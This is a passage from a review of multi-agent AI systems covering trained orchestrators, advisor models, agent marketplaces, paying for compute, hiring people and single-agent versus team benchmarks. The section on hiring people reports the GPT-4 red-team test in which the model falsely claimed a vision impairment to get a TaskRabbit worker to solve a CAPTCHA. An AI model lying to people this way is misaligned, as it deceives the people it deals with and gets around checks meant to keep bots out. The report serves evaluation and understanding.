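With a maximum of four steps, the penalty for the fourth is about three times the penalty for the first, for the same amount of computing. A long chain of agents is therefore worthwhile only if it improves the result enough to outweigh the added penalties. The method still scores every choice by the result of the whole run, so it does not directly address the problem of assigning credit to individual choices.

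Dang and colleagues tested Puppeteer on difficult arithmetic, multiple-choice questions, software writing and sentence writing. With a pool of large models, its average score rose from 68.9 early in training to 77.3 later. With a mixed pool of small models, the average rose only from 62.7 to 63.2, and scores fell on arithmetic and software writing. Learning which agent to choose may help less when none of them is very good, although a pool of copies of one small model improved from 50.7 to 61.5.

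The Conductor, by contrast, writes the whole plan before any worker starts. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to direct a fixed pool of seven worker models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The Conductor outputs three lists, which give the subtasks, the worker for each and the earlier answers that each worker is given. For one programming problem, it assigned one worker to devise an algorithm and another to write code using that algorithm.

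The Conductor receives a reward of 0 for a plan that a program can't read, 0.5 for a readable plan with a wrong final answer, and 1 for a readable plan with a correct one. Training used 960 problems and 200 rounds of GRPO. Nielsen and colleagues report that the Conductor began with simple divisions of labour and later added planning, checking and revision, although the reward doesn't specifically score any of these.

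On seven tests of mathematics, science, coding and general reasoning, the Conductor averaged 77.3 percent, compared with 74.8 percent for GPT-5, its best single worker. It came first on every test, but often narrowly. Its lead of 2.5 points on AIME25, a set of 30 competition problems, amounts to less than one problem. It can also call workers up to five times per question, so part of the gain comes from using more computation.

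A plan written in advance can't respond to what the workers find. Nielsen and colleagues therefore extended the Conductor so that it can choose itself as a worker, read the result of its first plan and write another. In a second extension, they gave the Conductor a random selection of the seven workers for each question, so that it learned to work without the full set.

### Comparing decisions from the same starting point

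*E³-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) addresses the credit problem by replaying parts of a run. The orchestrator sets one intermediate goal, or milestone, at a time. It writes a plan for the milestone, listing the subtasks, their dependencies and a worker for each subtask, and reads the results before setting the next milestone.

During training, the system picks a decision within a run, keeps everything before it, and has the orchestrator decide again. It then runs each alternative to the end. In the plastics example, one branch might sort the papers before reading the graphs and another do both at once. Because the branches share the same history up to that decision, any difference between their results comes from the decision itself or from chance afterward.

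Each decision receives three rewards. The first is for performance, the second is positive if the decision led to lower costs than its alternatives, and the third is 1 if the plan was valid and ran successfully. E³-Orch puts the rewards on a common scale before adding them, so that no single reward dominates the total.

The performance reward is the estimated probability that a decision has a higher success rate than one that failed every time in the same number of runs. It therefore depends on the amount of evidence as well as the success rate. A decision that led to success in one of two runs scores 0.80, and one that did so in four of eight scores about 0.99. A decision that never succeeded scores 0.50. Success in all eight runs would score barely higher than success in four, so the reward is better at separating decisions that sometimes work from those that never do than at separating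 good decisions from excellent ones. Even so, replacing it with the plain success rate lowered performance by 1.7 to 3.3 points.

The branching test is the most direct evidence here that better credit assignment helps. When Liu and colleagues trained the same orchestrator on separate, complete runs instead of branching, performance fell by 3.5 points in mathematics, 4.2 in simulated household and shopping tasks, and 4.2 on research questions. Removing the cost reward had a smaller effect on performance but increased the workers' token use by 24 to 82 percent.

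The trained orchestrator, another 7-billion-parameter model, also chose workers according to the task. The share of its calls that went to the cheaper of two workers rose from 59 to 75 percent on a mathematics test and fell from 55 to 32 percent on the household tasks. On each of seven benchmarks, with both sets of workers tested, E³-Orch beat the strongest competing system by 0.7 to 3.8 points.

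### Learning from workers before they finish

To test how well POrchestra adapts when its sub-agents ask for changes to their briefs, Feng and colleagues randomly removed a tool mid-task. The system recovered in 92 percent of cases, with an average delay of 1.67 steps. They also tried having the orchestrator check in at fixed intervals. More frequent checks helped it recover from such problems but added overhead and could interrupt sub-agents that didn't need help.

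The same requests provide a training signal, because a worker that asks for a missing tool is pointing to a specific flaw in its brief. The method works as follows:

1. A sub-agent reports a problem and suggests a change.
2. The model that serves as orchestrator judges whether its earlier decision caused the problem. An ambiguous instruction counts, but a user who changed the task halfway through does not.
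3. If the decision was at fault, the model writes a short hint about how to improve it.
4. The model considers the original decision again with the hint in view.
5. Training moves the model's decisions without the hint closer to its decisions with it.

If the plastics orchestrator left the page viewer out of a brief, the worker's request for it might produce the hint "include an image viewer when some papers are scans". The orchestrator would then learn to include one without being asked. A second part of the training rewards decisions made in successful runs.

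Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B in this way after it had imitated expert runs. Its success rate on GAIA rose from 67.5 percent untrained to 72.4 percent after imitation and 77.9 percent after the full method. On GAIA2, it rose from 29.7 to 43.8 and then 49.2 percent. Leaving out the workers' feedback reduced the final scores by 1.8 and 3.1 points, a small part of the total gain. The feedback mattered most on GAIA2 tasks with changing requirements or time limits, where the success rate fell by almost eight points without it.

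The approach depends on the second step, in which the model being trained assesses its own decisions. If it attributes a failure to the wrong decision, it will learn the wrong behavior. Keeping the reward for final success provides some protection, since learning the wrong behavior should eventually lower that reward.

### Comparing the gains

The reported gains are measured against quite different alternatives, so a larger number doesn't mean a better training method.

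| System | Test | Compared with | Alternative | Trained orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 swarm | BrowseComp | The same model alone, discarding old results | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| Puppeteer, large models | Average of four tests | Itself early in training | 68.9 | 77.3 |
| Conductor | Average of seven tests | GPT-5, its best worker | 74.8 | 77.3 |
| E³-Orch, GPT-5-mini workers | GAIA | The best competing orchestrator | 43.1 | 45.7 |
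| POrchestra | GAIA | The same orchestrator without training | 67.5 | 77.9 |

The rows for Puppeteer and POrchestra come closest to measuring what training adds, because the orchestrator and the system around it stay the same. The rows for Kimi and the Conductor compare a trained team with a single model. The row for E³-Orch compares it with another trained orchestrator that has the same base model and workers. That is a harder comparison, which helps explain the smaller gain.

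### Large and changing pools of workers

None of these experiments tests an orchestrator on a large pool of different workers that come and go. Kimi's swarm can have 300 sub-agents, but they are all versions of Kimi with different jobs. The Conductor's random selections always come from the same seven models. After training E³-Orch with two workers, Liu and colleagues added a third, and performance improved. That is encouraging, but three workers are far fewer than the hundreds of services a marketplace might have.

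Delegation is harder to learn when there are more workers to choose from. Seven workers can be assigned to a five-step plan in 16,807 ways (7⁵), and 300 workers in about 2.4 trillion. Training could try only a tiny fraction of those 2.4 trillion, so the orchestrator would have to rely on descriptions of workers it had never used. E³-Orch already chooses workers using short profiles of their abilities, cost and tools. Its success with the third worker suggests that this can work when the profiles are accurate, but suppliers that want business have a reason to exaggerate in them.

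An orchestrator trained with frozen workers learns the strengths of particular versions, but a provider may at any time replace a model under the same name or raise its price. E³-Orch kept its lead when Liu and colleagues replaced small workers with GPT-5-mini, so some of what it learned carries over to better workers. They did not test a worker that became worse or more expensive in the middle of a task, when the orchestrator would have to detect the change from the results and stop sending it work.

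## Calling on outside models, services and people

A sub-agent that runs on the same model as the orchestrator has a fresh context window but no new knowledge, whatever role it is given. It may catch careless mistakes because it reads the work afresh, but it probably shares the orchestrator's misconceptions.

An agent has to get knowledge it lacks from an outside source. A stronger or specialised model may have more knowledge of chemistry. An agent run by another company may have private data or better software. A laboratory can measure something that nobody has published, and a person can give a professional judgement or inspect something on site. These sources differ greatly in price and in how easily the agent can check the results.

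### Consulting a stronger model

Orchestrators often delegate to workers that run on cheaper models. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) turns this around. A cheaper model, called the executor, does the whole task and asks a stronger model, the adviser, for help at difficult points. According to Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, a consultation works like this:

1. The executor calls a tool named "advisor" and leaves the input empty.
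2. Anthropic's server sends the adviser the full transcript, including the standing instructions, the tool definitions and all results so far.
3. The adviser, which has no tools of its own, writes a plan or a correction, typically 400 to 700 tokens long.
4. The server passes on the advice without the adviser's reasoning, and the executor carries on.

The executor therefore decides only when to ask. It doesn't write a brief, so it can't omit a crucial fact or add a guess, as GPT-5 did when it turned a novel into a song. But the adviser has to read everything at its own higher price, including any mistaken assumptions the executor has made.

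When Anthropic's newest Opus models are the advisers, their advice also comes back encrypted, so the executor can use it but the developer can't read it. Someone checking the plastics agent's work could see that it asked for help and then changed its method, but not what the advice said.

### When to ask

A consultation is worth paying for when:

(p₁ − p₀) × V > C

Here p₀ is the chance of success without advice, p₁ the chance with it, V the value of a success and C the cost of asking. Suppose advice on grouping the plastics papers costs 10 cents and raises the chance of a correct grouping from 60 to 80 percent. Asking is worthwhile if a correct grouping is worth more than 50 cents. If the executor was already 95 percent likely to succeed and advice raises this to 97 percent, a correct grouping has to be worth more than $5. This is one reason advice is worth less as the executor's ability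 approaches the adviser's.

The executor doesn't know these probabilities, and a model that is confidently wrong has no obvious reason to ask for advice. Anthropic's suggested instructions for coding therefore tell the executor to consult the adviser after it has looked at the relevant files but before it commits to an approach, when errors keep recurring, when it is thinking of changing course, and when it believes it has finished. It should save its work before that final check, in case the session ends while it waits. If the advice conflicts with evidence it has already found, it should raise the conflict in another call to the adviser. According to Anthropic, Claude Code consults its adviser at similar points.

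Anthropic tested two ways of getting executors to consult more often. One was a reminder, sent before the second turn if the executor had not yet consulted. The other was a set of instructions with a strict rule to consult before first changing a file. The effects below are approximate changes in success rate, in percentage points.

| Executor and work | Method | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | Reminder | +7 |
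| Sonnet | Reminder | None measurable |
| Opus | Reminder | Slightly negative |
| Tasks where the first consultation normally came at turn 7 or later | Reminder | −3 to −4 |
| Haiku, coding | Strict rule | +7.5 |
| Haiku, web research | Strict rule | −4 |
| Opus, tasks on which it asked too rarely | Strict rule | +7 to +10 |
| Opus, mixed tasks | Strict rule | About 0 |

Asking too early seems to do harm because the transcript doesn't yet give the adviser much to work with. Between 74 and 98 percent of the reminded executors consulted immediately, whether or not they had read enough for the advice to be useful, and an early call can replace a better one later. In the plastics example, the agent would do better to consult after reading a few methods sections than on its first turn.

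### What the advice achieves

The clearest result in Anthropic's launch tests is for its small model, Haiku 4.5, on the web research questions of BrowseComp. Haiku answered 19.7 percent correctly alone and 41.2 percent with Opus 4.6 as its adviser. The adviser couldn't search the web, so it must have contributed better plans, corrections or things it remembered. Haiku with advice still scored 29 percent lower than the mid-sized Sonnet 4.6 working alone, but it cost 85 percent less per task, or about a fifth as much per correct answer (0.15 ÷ 0.71).

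The result for Sonnet is harder to interpret. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of software problems in nine programming languages, adding Opus as an adviser raised Sonnet's score by 2.7 points and cut the cost per task by 11.9 percent. Advice can save money by keeping the executor from spending a long time on the wrong approach. But Sonnet used extended reasoning only when it worked alone, and received special coding instructions only when it had an adviser. Some of the saving, and possibly some of the gain, may come from those differences.

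Developers can also train the adviser. Daily Dose of Data Science, a newsletter, reports that a trained adviser cut the steps Gemini 3 Pro took on software tasks from 31.7 to 26.3, with the same share of problems solved. This training improves the advice, but knowing when to ask for it is a separate skill. Reinforcement learning could in principle teach the executor that skill by penalizing each consultation, much as Puppeteer's reward penalizes computation.

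### Finding and judging an unfamiliar agent

A developer picks the adviser in advance. To get help from an agent that somebody else built, an orchestrator has to find candidates and decide which of them can do the job.

An agent usually finds outside agents through published descriptions. Under Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google introduced in 2025, an agent's provider publishes an "agent card" giving its name, skills, network address and login method. A registry collects descriptions like these so that other agents can search them. The provider writes the description, however, and can list "expert in polymer degradation" whether or not the agent has that skill.

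OneManCompany, a system from April 2026, is meant to provide better evidence. In *From Skills to Talent*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) modelled it on a firm whose only human is the chief executive. Agents fill the other posts, including human resources manager and chief operating officer. The firm recruits from the Talent Market, an online collection of agent packages called Talents. Each Talent contains a role description, instructions, tools, scripts, files of specialist knowledge and benchmark results. It doesn't include the program that runs it, so the same Talent can work inside Claude Code or another supported system.

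When a supervising agent's plan requires an ability that the current staff lack, the human resources agent searches the market for candidates. It ranks them by how well their skills match and how other users have rated them. Once the human chief executive approves a candidate, the system installs the agent, sets up its tools and adds it to the staff.

Talents reach the market in three ways. People upload packages for others to review, firms share agents that have performed well for them, and an AI system assembles new packages from skills and tools it finds on the web. The assembled packages cover fields where nobody has contributed an agent, and buyers have the least experience to go on in those fields. A newly assembled polymer specialist, for example, would have no ratings from past users.

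Ratings and benchmark results also have limits for packages with a history. A high rating may come from users who had easier tasks or never noticed the mistakes. A benchmark result measures a particular combination of package, model and software, so a score that a Talent earned on a strong model may not hold on a weaker one. Because much of a Talent consists of instructions, hiring one that runs on the orchestrator's own model may add little beyond its tools and knowledge files.

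A trial on the buyer's own work gives more direct evidence, if it is long enough. The plastics researcher could sort a few papers by hand and check whether a candidate sorts them the same way. A candidate that sorts only 70 percent of papers correctly would still get five out of five about one time in six (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17), but ten out of ten only about one time in 35.

OneManCompany relies more on supervision after hiring. A supervisor must accept each piece of work before other tasks can build on it, and after three rounds of review the decision goes to a higher level. The human resources agent also assesses each employee every three projects. An agent that fails three assessments in a row goes on an improvement plan, and it is removed if it fails once more. An agent that fails every assessment could therefore stay for 12 projects, though supervisors might reject most of its work in the meantime.

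Yu and colleagues tested the system on PRDBench, a set of 50 software projects. It completed 84.67 percent of them, 15.48 points more than the best earlier result. The human resources agent hired the team (an engineer, an architect and a code reviewer) at the start of the first project, so the test provides little evidence of how well the market works in the middle of a task. The firm's founding agent ran on a small Gemini model, while at least the engineer and the architect ran on Claude Code. The recruits therefore probably had a stronger model, which may explain more of the success than their job descriptions do.

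### Spending money on a better result

Buying outside help also requires judgement about what is worth the money. FrontierML, which the company Induction Labs published on 13 October 2026, tests a narrow form of this. An agent receives a machine-learning task, a few examples, 12 hours on an ordinary computer and a wallet containing $10, $50 or $200. It has to produce a trained model, which the testers then run on examples the agent has not seen. There are 21 tasks, in areas such as language-model training, vision, computer use and games. (Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes an unrelated benchmark of the same name from another company, Synthetic Sciences.)

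| | $10 | $50 | $200 | Gain from $10 to $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human researcher | 56.0 | – | 66.1 | 10.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.4 | 52.4 | 58.8 | 13.4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 25.5 | – | 29.6 | 4.1 |

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 481*, calls these figures "boosts", while EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026) reports the ones for the two AI models as scores. Either way, the difference between two budgets is the same. Opus gained slightly more than the human researcher from the extra $190, but at $200 it was still 7.3 points behind and only a little better than the researcher at $10. Each extra point cost Opus about $6 per task between $10 and $50, but about $23 between $50 and $200.

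These results only partly support Clark's conclusion that AI systems are learning to subcontract, because the agents use the wallet to pay for computing, data and the use of other models, which are closer to inputs than to subcontractors. On a screenshot-generation task, the best agent further trained an existing image model, while other agents that scored well had a language model write a drawing program. The finished model also has to run on a machine with no network connection, so an agent can't win by paying an outside service to answer the test questions. Agents never have to choose between contractors, agree on terms or deal with bad work. Induction Labs mentions marketplaces for human workers as a possible addition, but the current tests don't include them.

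The pattern also differs from one reported by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. METR compares spending on agents with spending on people and finds that agents currently do better at low budgets and worse at high ones. It calls the budget at which the two perform equally the agent's "expenditure horizon". In FrontierML, the human is ahead at both the lowest and highest budgets, and the gap narrows as the budget grows. The two comparisons don't necessarily conflict, because FrontierML measures what each does with a given amount of supplies and leaves out the cost of the researcher's time, which $10 wouldn't cover.

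Agents have done much worse when they had to decide what customers would pay for. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents start real businesses with real money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three leading models each ran five businesses, with $1,000 per business, a debit card, a browser and the ability to start sub-agents. All 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra made no sales but came first, with an average loss of $89, mainly because it spent so little. Few human founders would turn a profit in 77 hours either, but the results show how much easier it is to judge spending when a benchmark supplies the goal and the score.

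### Laboratories

Some questions have no answer in any model or document. If two of the plastics papers disagree because one used dry soil and the other used wet soil, someone may have to bury plastic and measure it.

Petrichor, a startup, offers a biology laboratory that agents can use as a tool. According to Clark, a model can describe an experiment in plain language or a structured format, send it to the lab and receive the results without a person relaying messages. The company's staff still carry out the physical work, for safety reasons, EconoTimes reports. This description of the service comes from the company and doesn't establish how well agents design experiments. If an agent orders the wrong experiment, even accurate results won't answer its question, and it can't rerun the experiment in seconds as it could with code.

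### Hiring people

The best-known story of an AI hiring a person comes from OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4. The card describes a test by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, in which the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, an online market for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out). When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 said it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The exchange showed that a model could persuade a person to help and would deceive them to do so. But the experiment was staged, and it doesn't show that GPT-4 could find, hire and manage workers by itself.

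By 2026, there were services built for agents to hire people. RentAHuman lets agents search for people by skill, location and hourly rate, book them, and pay through an account that releases the money when the task is done. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) explains that an agent can connect through an MCP server and hire a person with an ordinary tool call. Software can also connect with an access key, and people can post jobs through a website.

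The platform's homepage figures make the business look larger than they establish. The homepage advertised 539,000 registered workers and a figure of 12,049, which a visitor could easily take for the number of jobs on offer. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* examined the public listings in February 2026 and concluded that 12,049 is best understood as the total number of places for workers in all listings to date, so a single listing for 100 people would add 100. Even on that count, there were about 45 registered workers for every place ever advertised. Neither figure shows how many people did a job and got paid.

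It is also hard to tell how many of the employers were agents. Each listing is labeled by whether it came through the MCP server, an access key or the website. The label separates listings that people typed in from those that software submitted, but a person may have written the job and used a program only to post it. A listing would count as a documented case of an agent hiring someone only if a record showed that the agent itself chose to seek help and selected the worker.

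In a more ordinary and better-documented case, the chatbot on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, passes customer problems it can't resolve to human workers. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports that the customer service system had about 38,000 workers in 2024 and handled up to a million chats a day at busy times. The workers were freelancers paid by the piece, as they might be on RentAHuman. But Alibaba recruited them, set their pay and wrote the procedures they follow, and the chatbot doesn't choose the worker or negotiate a price.

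The plastics agent could hire a person for expertise or physical access. A polymer chemist could say which measurements are comparable, but the agent might struggle to judge the answer because it lacks that knowledge itself. Someone near the right library could photograph a page missing from a scanned journal. That is easier to check, but the agent can't visit the library, so it depends on whatever proof the worker sends. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (2026) examines this reliance on workers' proof in RentAHuman's listings. For the missing page, a photograph showing the journal's title and page number might be enough, but a claim to have searched the shelves and found nothing would be much harder to prove.

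## When extra agents help and when they get in the way

Every helper an agent recruits uses more tokens, and extra tokens often improve results without any helper. A single agent can use them to think for longer, or to answer a question several times and take the most common answer. If a team beats one agent that had a much smaller token budget, the recruiting may have contributed nothing, so a fair test gives both the same budget.

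### Debates, votes and equal budgets

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine published studies with this problem in mind. In one of them, five copies of a model answered a question, read one another's answers and revised their own. Averaged over 14 combinations of model and test, a single answer was right 67.0 percent of the time and the debate 71.5 percent. But a majority vote among the five original answers scored 74.7 percent, about three points higher than the debate. The debate did better than a single answer because it started with five answers, and the discussion itself lowered the score.

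Debates also cost more than the number of agents suggests, because each agent has to read what the others wrote. One debate uses as many tokens as this number of separate answers:

answers = K × T + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

Here K is the number of agents, T the number of rounds and r the answer's share of the tokens in a single call. With five agents, three rounds and an r of 0.2, the sum is 15 + 8 = 23, so a fair comparison would be a vote among 23 answers from one model. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran a debate of this size with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro. The debate scored 56.7 percent, while a vote among 16 answers scored 58.1 percent with 29 percent fewer tokens. The difference in scores could easily be due to chance.

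In the published studies, teams of agents beat a single answer from one model in 123 of 318 comparisons, but 53 of those wins disappeared when the lone model could answer several times. Teams scored 4.2 points lower on average than a lone model given several answers or a matched budget. These figures don't show how often teams fail in general, because six of the nine studies began as sceptical audits.

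The *PACE* method rests on a rule that helps in reading any claim about teams. A team has shown a benefit from coordination only if it outperforms a single agent that used at least as much compute. If it does no better than a single agent that used less, it has shown no benefit.

### The same amount of thinking

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares a single agent with a team on questions that require linking several facts. Both could use up to the same total number of tokens for reasoning before answering, so the team had to share them among its workers. The table gives the average accuracy over four models and two sets of questions.

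| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Chain of workers | Parallel subtasks | Specialist roles | Debate | Judge picks an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 38.3% | 39.8% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

Tran and Kiela set aside the first row because 100 tokens are too few for useful reasoning by either a single agent or a team. From 1,000 tokens upwards, the single agent had the highest average, but by 10,000 three of the five team designs were within a point of it. The budget was an upper limit, and the single agent usually used less of it than the teams did.

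They explain the result with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Y is the right answer, C is everything the single agent can see, and M is the set of messages that a team's members derive from C. The function I measures how much information one variable gives about another. Because M is derived from C, it can't contain more information about Y than C does, so an ideal reader would do at least as well with C as with M.

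Real models use their context imperfectly. When Tran and Kiela replaced 30 percent of the context's tokens with random ones, the single agent still did better. At 70 percent, the chain of workers did clearly better, perhaps because working in steps helped separate the remaining facts from the noise. Adding irrelevant sentences on similar topics narrowed the single agent's lead but didn't reverse it.

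The theorem also assumes that the messages come only from C. A sub-agent that searches the web can bring back facts that were never in the orchestrator's context, and Tran and Kiela did not test agents with tools. Their result therefore applies to dividing up the reasoning about a question, but provides little evidence about dividing up a search.

### Anthropic's research system and its later advice

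The best-known commercial team of agents is built for search. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes the lead agent and sub-agents behind Claude Research. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the cheaper Sonnet 4 as sub-agents, the system outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2 percent on the company's internal test. The wording suggests a relative gain, which would turn a score of 40 into 76. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team split the companies among sub-agents and found the answer, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

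The team had a much larger token budget than the single agent. In Anthropic's data, a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a team about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, token use alone explained 80 percent of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that teams work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". The 90.2 percent result is therefore evidence that a team can use a large number of tokens effectively, but it doesn't establish that a team would outperform a single agent if both used the same number.

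Extra sub-agents did not help when the lead agent divided the work badly. In an early version of Anthropic's system, it gave them instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic then instructed the lead agent to use one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for simple fact-finding, and two to four sub-agents with 10 to 15 calls each for direct comparisons.

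Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 2026) seems to give developers the opposite advice. In comparisons across several companies' deployments, a single agent with skills frequently produced better work than a set of sub-agents, often at lower cost and with less delay. It also frequently did better than a single agent with all its instructions in one prompt. One company had built a customer-facing agent out of a dozen specialists, and found that the specialists slowed it down and made a consistent style hard to maintain. Many companies had given each department its own sub-agent, so the system's structure matched the organisation chart instead of the work.

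The advice keeps sub-agents under any of three conditions:

- a single agent measurably gets worse because its context window is too full
- several tasks need to run in parallel, each with a fresh context window that can be thrown away afterwards
- a single agent struggles to choose the right tools, or its instructions conflict

Claude Research meets the second condition and, on large questions, the first. One sub-agent can list the directors of one company without knowing anything about the directors of another. In a conversation with a customer, however, every reply depends on the order, the complaint and what the agent has already promised, and each handover can lose some of this information. Anthropic still uses its research system and cites it in the later article. Models also improved in the 16 months between the two publications, and according to the newer one, they no longer needed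 much of the structure in companies' designs.

Independent research supports parts of this advice. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports that one agent with skills performed nearly as well as a team, with far fewer tokens and less delay. Beyond a certain number of skills, the agent became worse at picking the right one. The main cause was similarity between skills, more than the size of the library, and arranging the skills in a hierarchy helped. A developer who meets the third condition could therefore try reorganising the skills before splitting up the agent. *When Single Agent Is Enough* (Li, Dam and Ahmed, 2026) found that single agents performed about as well as teams of specialists in automated code review, and sometimes better.

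### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

The broadest controlled comparison of single agents and teams is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which covers 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design. Teams and single agents had the same prompts, tools and maximum number of iterations. The four team designs were independent agents whose outputs a program simply joined, a centralised team with an orchestrator, a decentralised team that debated, and a hybrid with an orchestrator and some discussion among the workers.

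| Benchmark | Single agent | Centralised team | Highest team score reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | 63.1% (centralised) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% (decentralised) |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% (decentralised) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | 50.6% | 51.1% (hybrid) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% (independent) |
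| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | 34.6% (hybrid) |

The results ranged from a relative gain of 80.8 percent to a relative loss of 70.0 percent, with the largest loss for independent agents on PlanCraft. The average over all team designs and benchmarks, a loss of 0.3 percent, is a poor guide to any particular task.

The financial questions divided well. One agent could read news and regulatory developments, another a company's official filings and a third its operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. In PlanCraft, however, each move depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory.

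The messages also used up the token budget. Centralised teams averaged 27.7 turns and single agents 7.2. Kim and colleagues state that both had about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, which works out at roughly 670 per turn for the single agent and 170 for the team.

They also propose a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds in more than about 45 percent of cases. It held for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software repair and command-line work. But on the office tasks, where the single agent already scored 62.9 percent, the debating team still gained 3.5 points, and on Terminal-Bench the centralised team did worse than a single agent that scored only 34.4 percent. The statistical term behind the threshold is also no longer significant once the analysis accounts for all the data coming from just six benchmarks. Whether a task divides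 into separate parts seems to be a better guide than how often a single agent succeeds at it.

The review *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that teams are easiest to justify when their members really differ, for example in permissions, models, owners or verifiable expertise. In the plastics example, a chemistry model meets that standard, but copies of the orchestrator's own model don't.

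### Searching for flaws and building a game

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) includes one experiment in which agents could work almost independently and another in which they had to build on each other's code.

In the first, 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. Each ran on its own virtual machine, and all had the same instructions. They shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings. A separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was genuine and new. Anthropic compared this swarm with independent agents, each assigned to a particular part of the code. Both groups used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model.

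| | Coordinating swarm | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Tokens per flaw | About 102,000 | About 310,000 |

On these totals, the swarm was three times as efficient, but much of that advantage seems to come from its freedom to choose where to search. Roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the core code, where the independent agents had not been told to look. When Anthropic counted only flaws in the core code, the cost per flaw was similar for both. Independent agents might also have done better if they had been free to choose where to search.

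The swarm did show some useful coordination, since its agents built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. But it found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, despite using four times as many tokens. The model also mattered a great deal, as a swarm running on Claude Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws.

In the second experiment, swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to create a text-based fantasy game in a shared codebase. Agents changed the game by submitting pull requests, which are proposed edits that take effect when someone merges them. Larger swarms merged a smaller share of their requests, and the drop was steep for the older models. The 80-agent swarms opened 876 requests with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, but they merged few of them, often because the requests conflicted.

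Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their requests, but largely because the agents avoided collaborating. The typical agent kept to files it had written almost entirely itself. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a substantial amount of shared code. Assigning roles in advance or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and the games were bad in every version. Anthropic did not compare the swarms with a single agent, so the experiment is better evidence about how coordination changes with size than about whether a team was worth having.

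### What coding teams get for their money

Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) did include single agents in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*. They used 200 tasks from ProgramBench, in which an agent receives a working program and its documentation, but not its code, and must write a new program that behaves the same way. Teams running on GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than a single agent but cost three to seven times as much, so a single agent with an equal budget might have closed some of the gap.

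The researchers instead asked where extra money did the most good:

efficiency = (team's score − single agent's score) / (team's cost − single agent's cost)

A team gained 3.8 points per extra $100 when its workers only explored the program and planned, while the lead wrote and tested the code. When the workers also helped write and test the code, the score was about the same, but the cost doubled and the gain fell to 1.4 points per extra $100. Help with planning was the most useful here because the main difficulty was finding out how the hidden program behaved, which many workers could do at once. On a small second benchmark that supplied the code's layout, help with writing was the most useful.

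Cheap workers were also good value for planning. With the same lead but workers running on the much cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna, efficiency rose to 51 points per extra $100. When the cheap workers wrote code instead, the team scored lower than the lead working alone. Planning teams kept improving up to 16 workers, the largest size tested, but adding programmers and testers beyond four didn't help.

These results differ from those of Kim and colleagues on where to put the strongest model. Samway and colleagues found that the result depended largely on the lead's ability. In the web research tests by Kim and colleagues, however, centralised teams did better with strong sub-agents than with a strong orchestrator. The tasks may explain the difference. In the best ProgramBench teams, the lead wrote the final program, while in web research the sub-agents had to find the facts.

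*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) puts the efficient team size for building applications at about eight agents, because token use per agent was lowest there. But total token use kept rising with every agent added, and lower use per agent doesn't mean the application was better. A more detailed plan for sizing teams would need to account for quality as well as token use.

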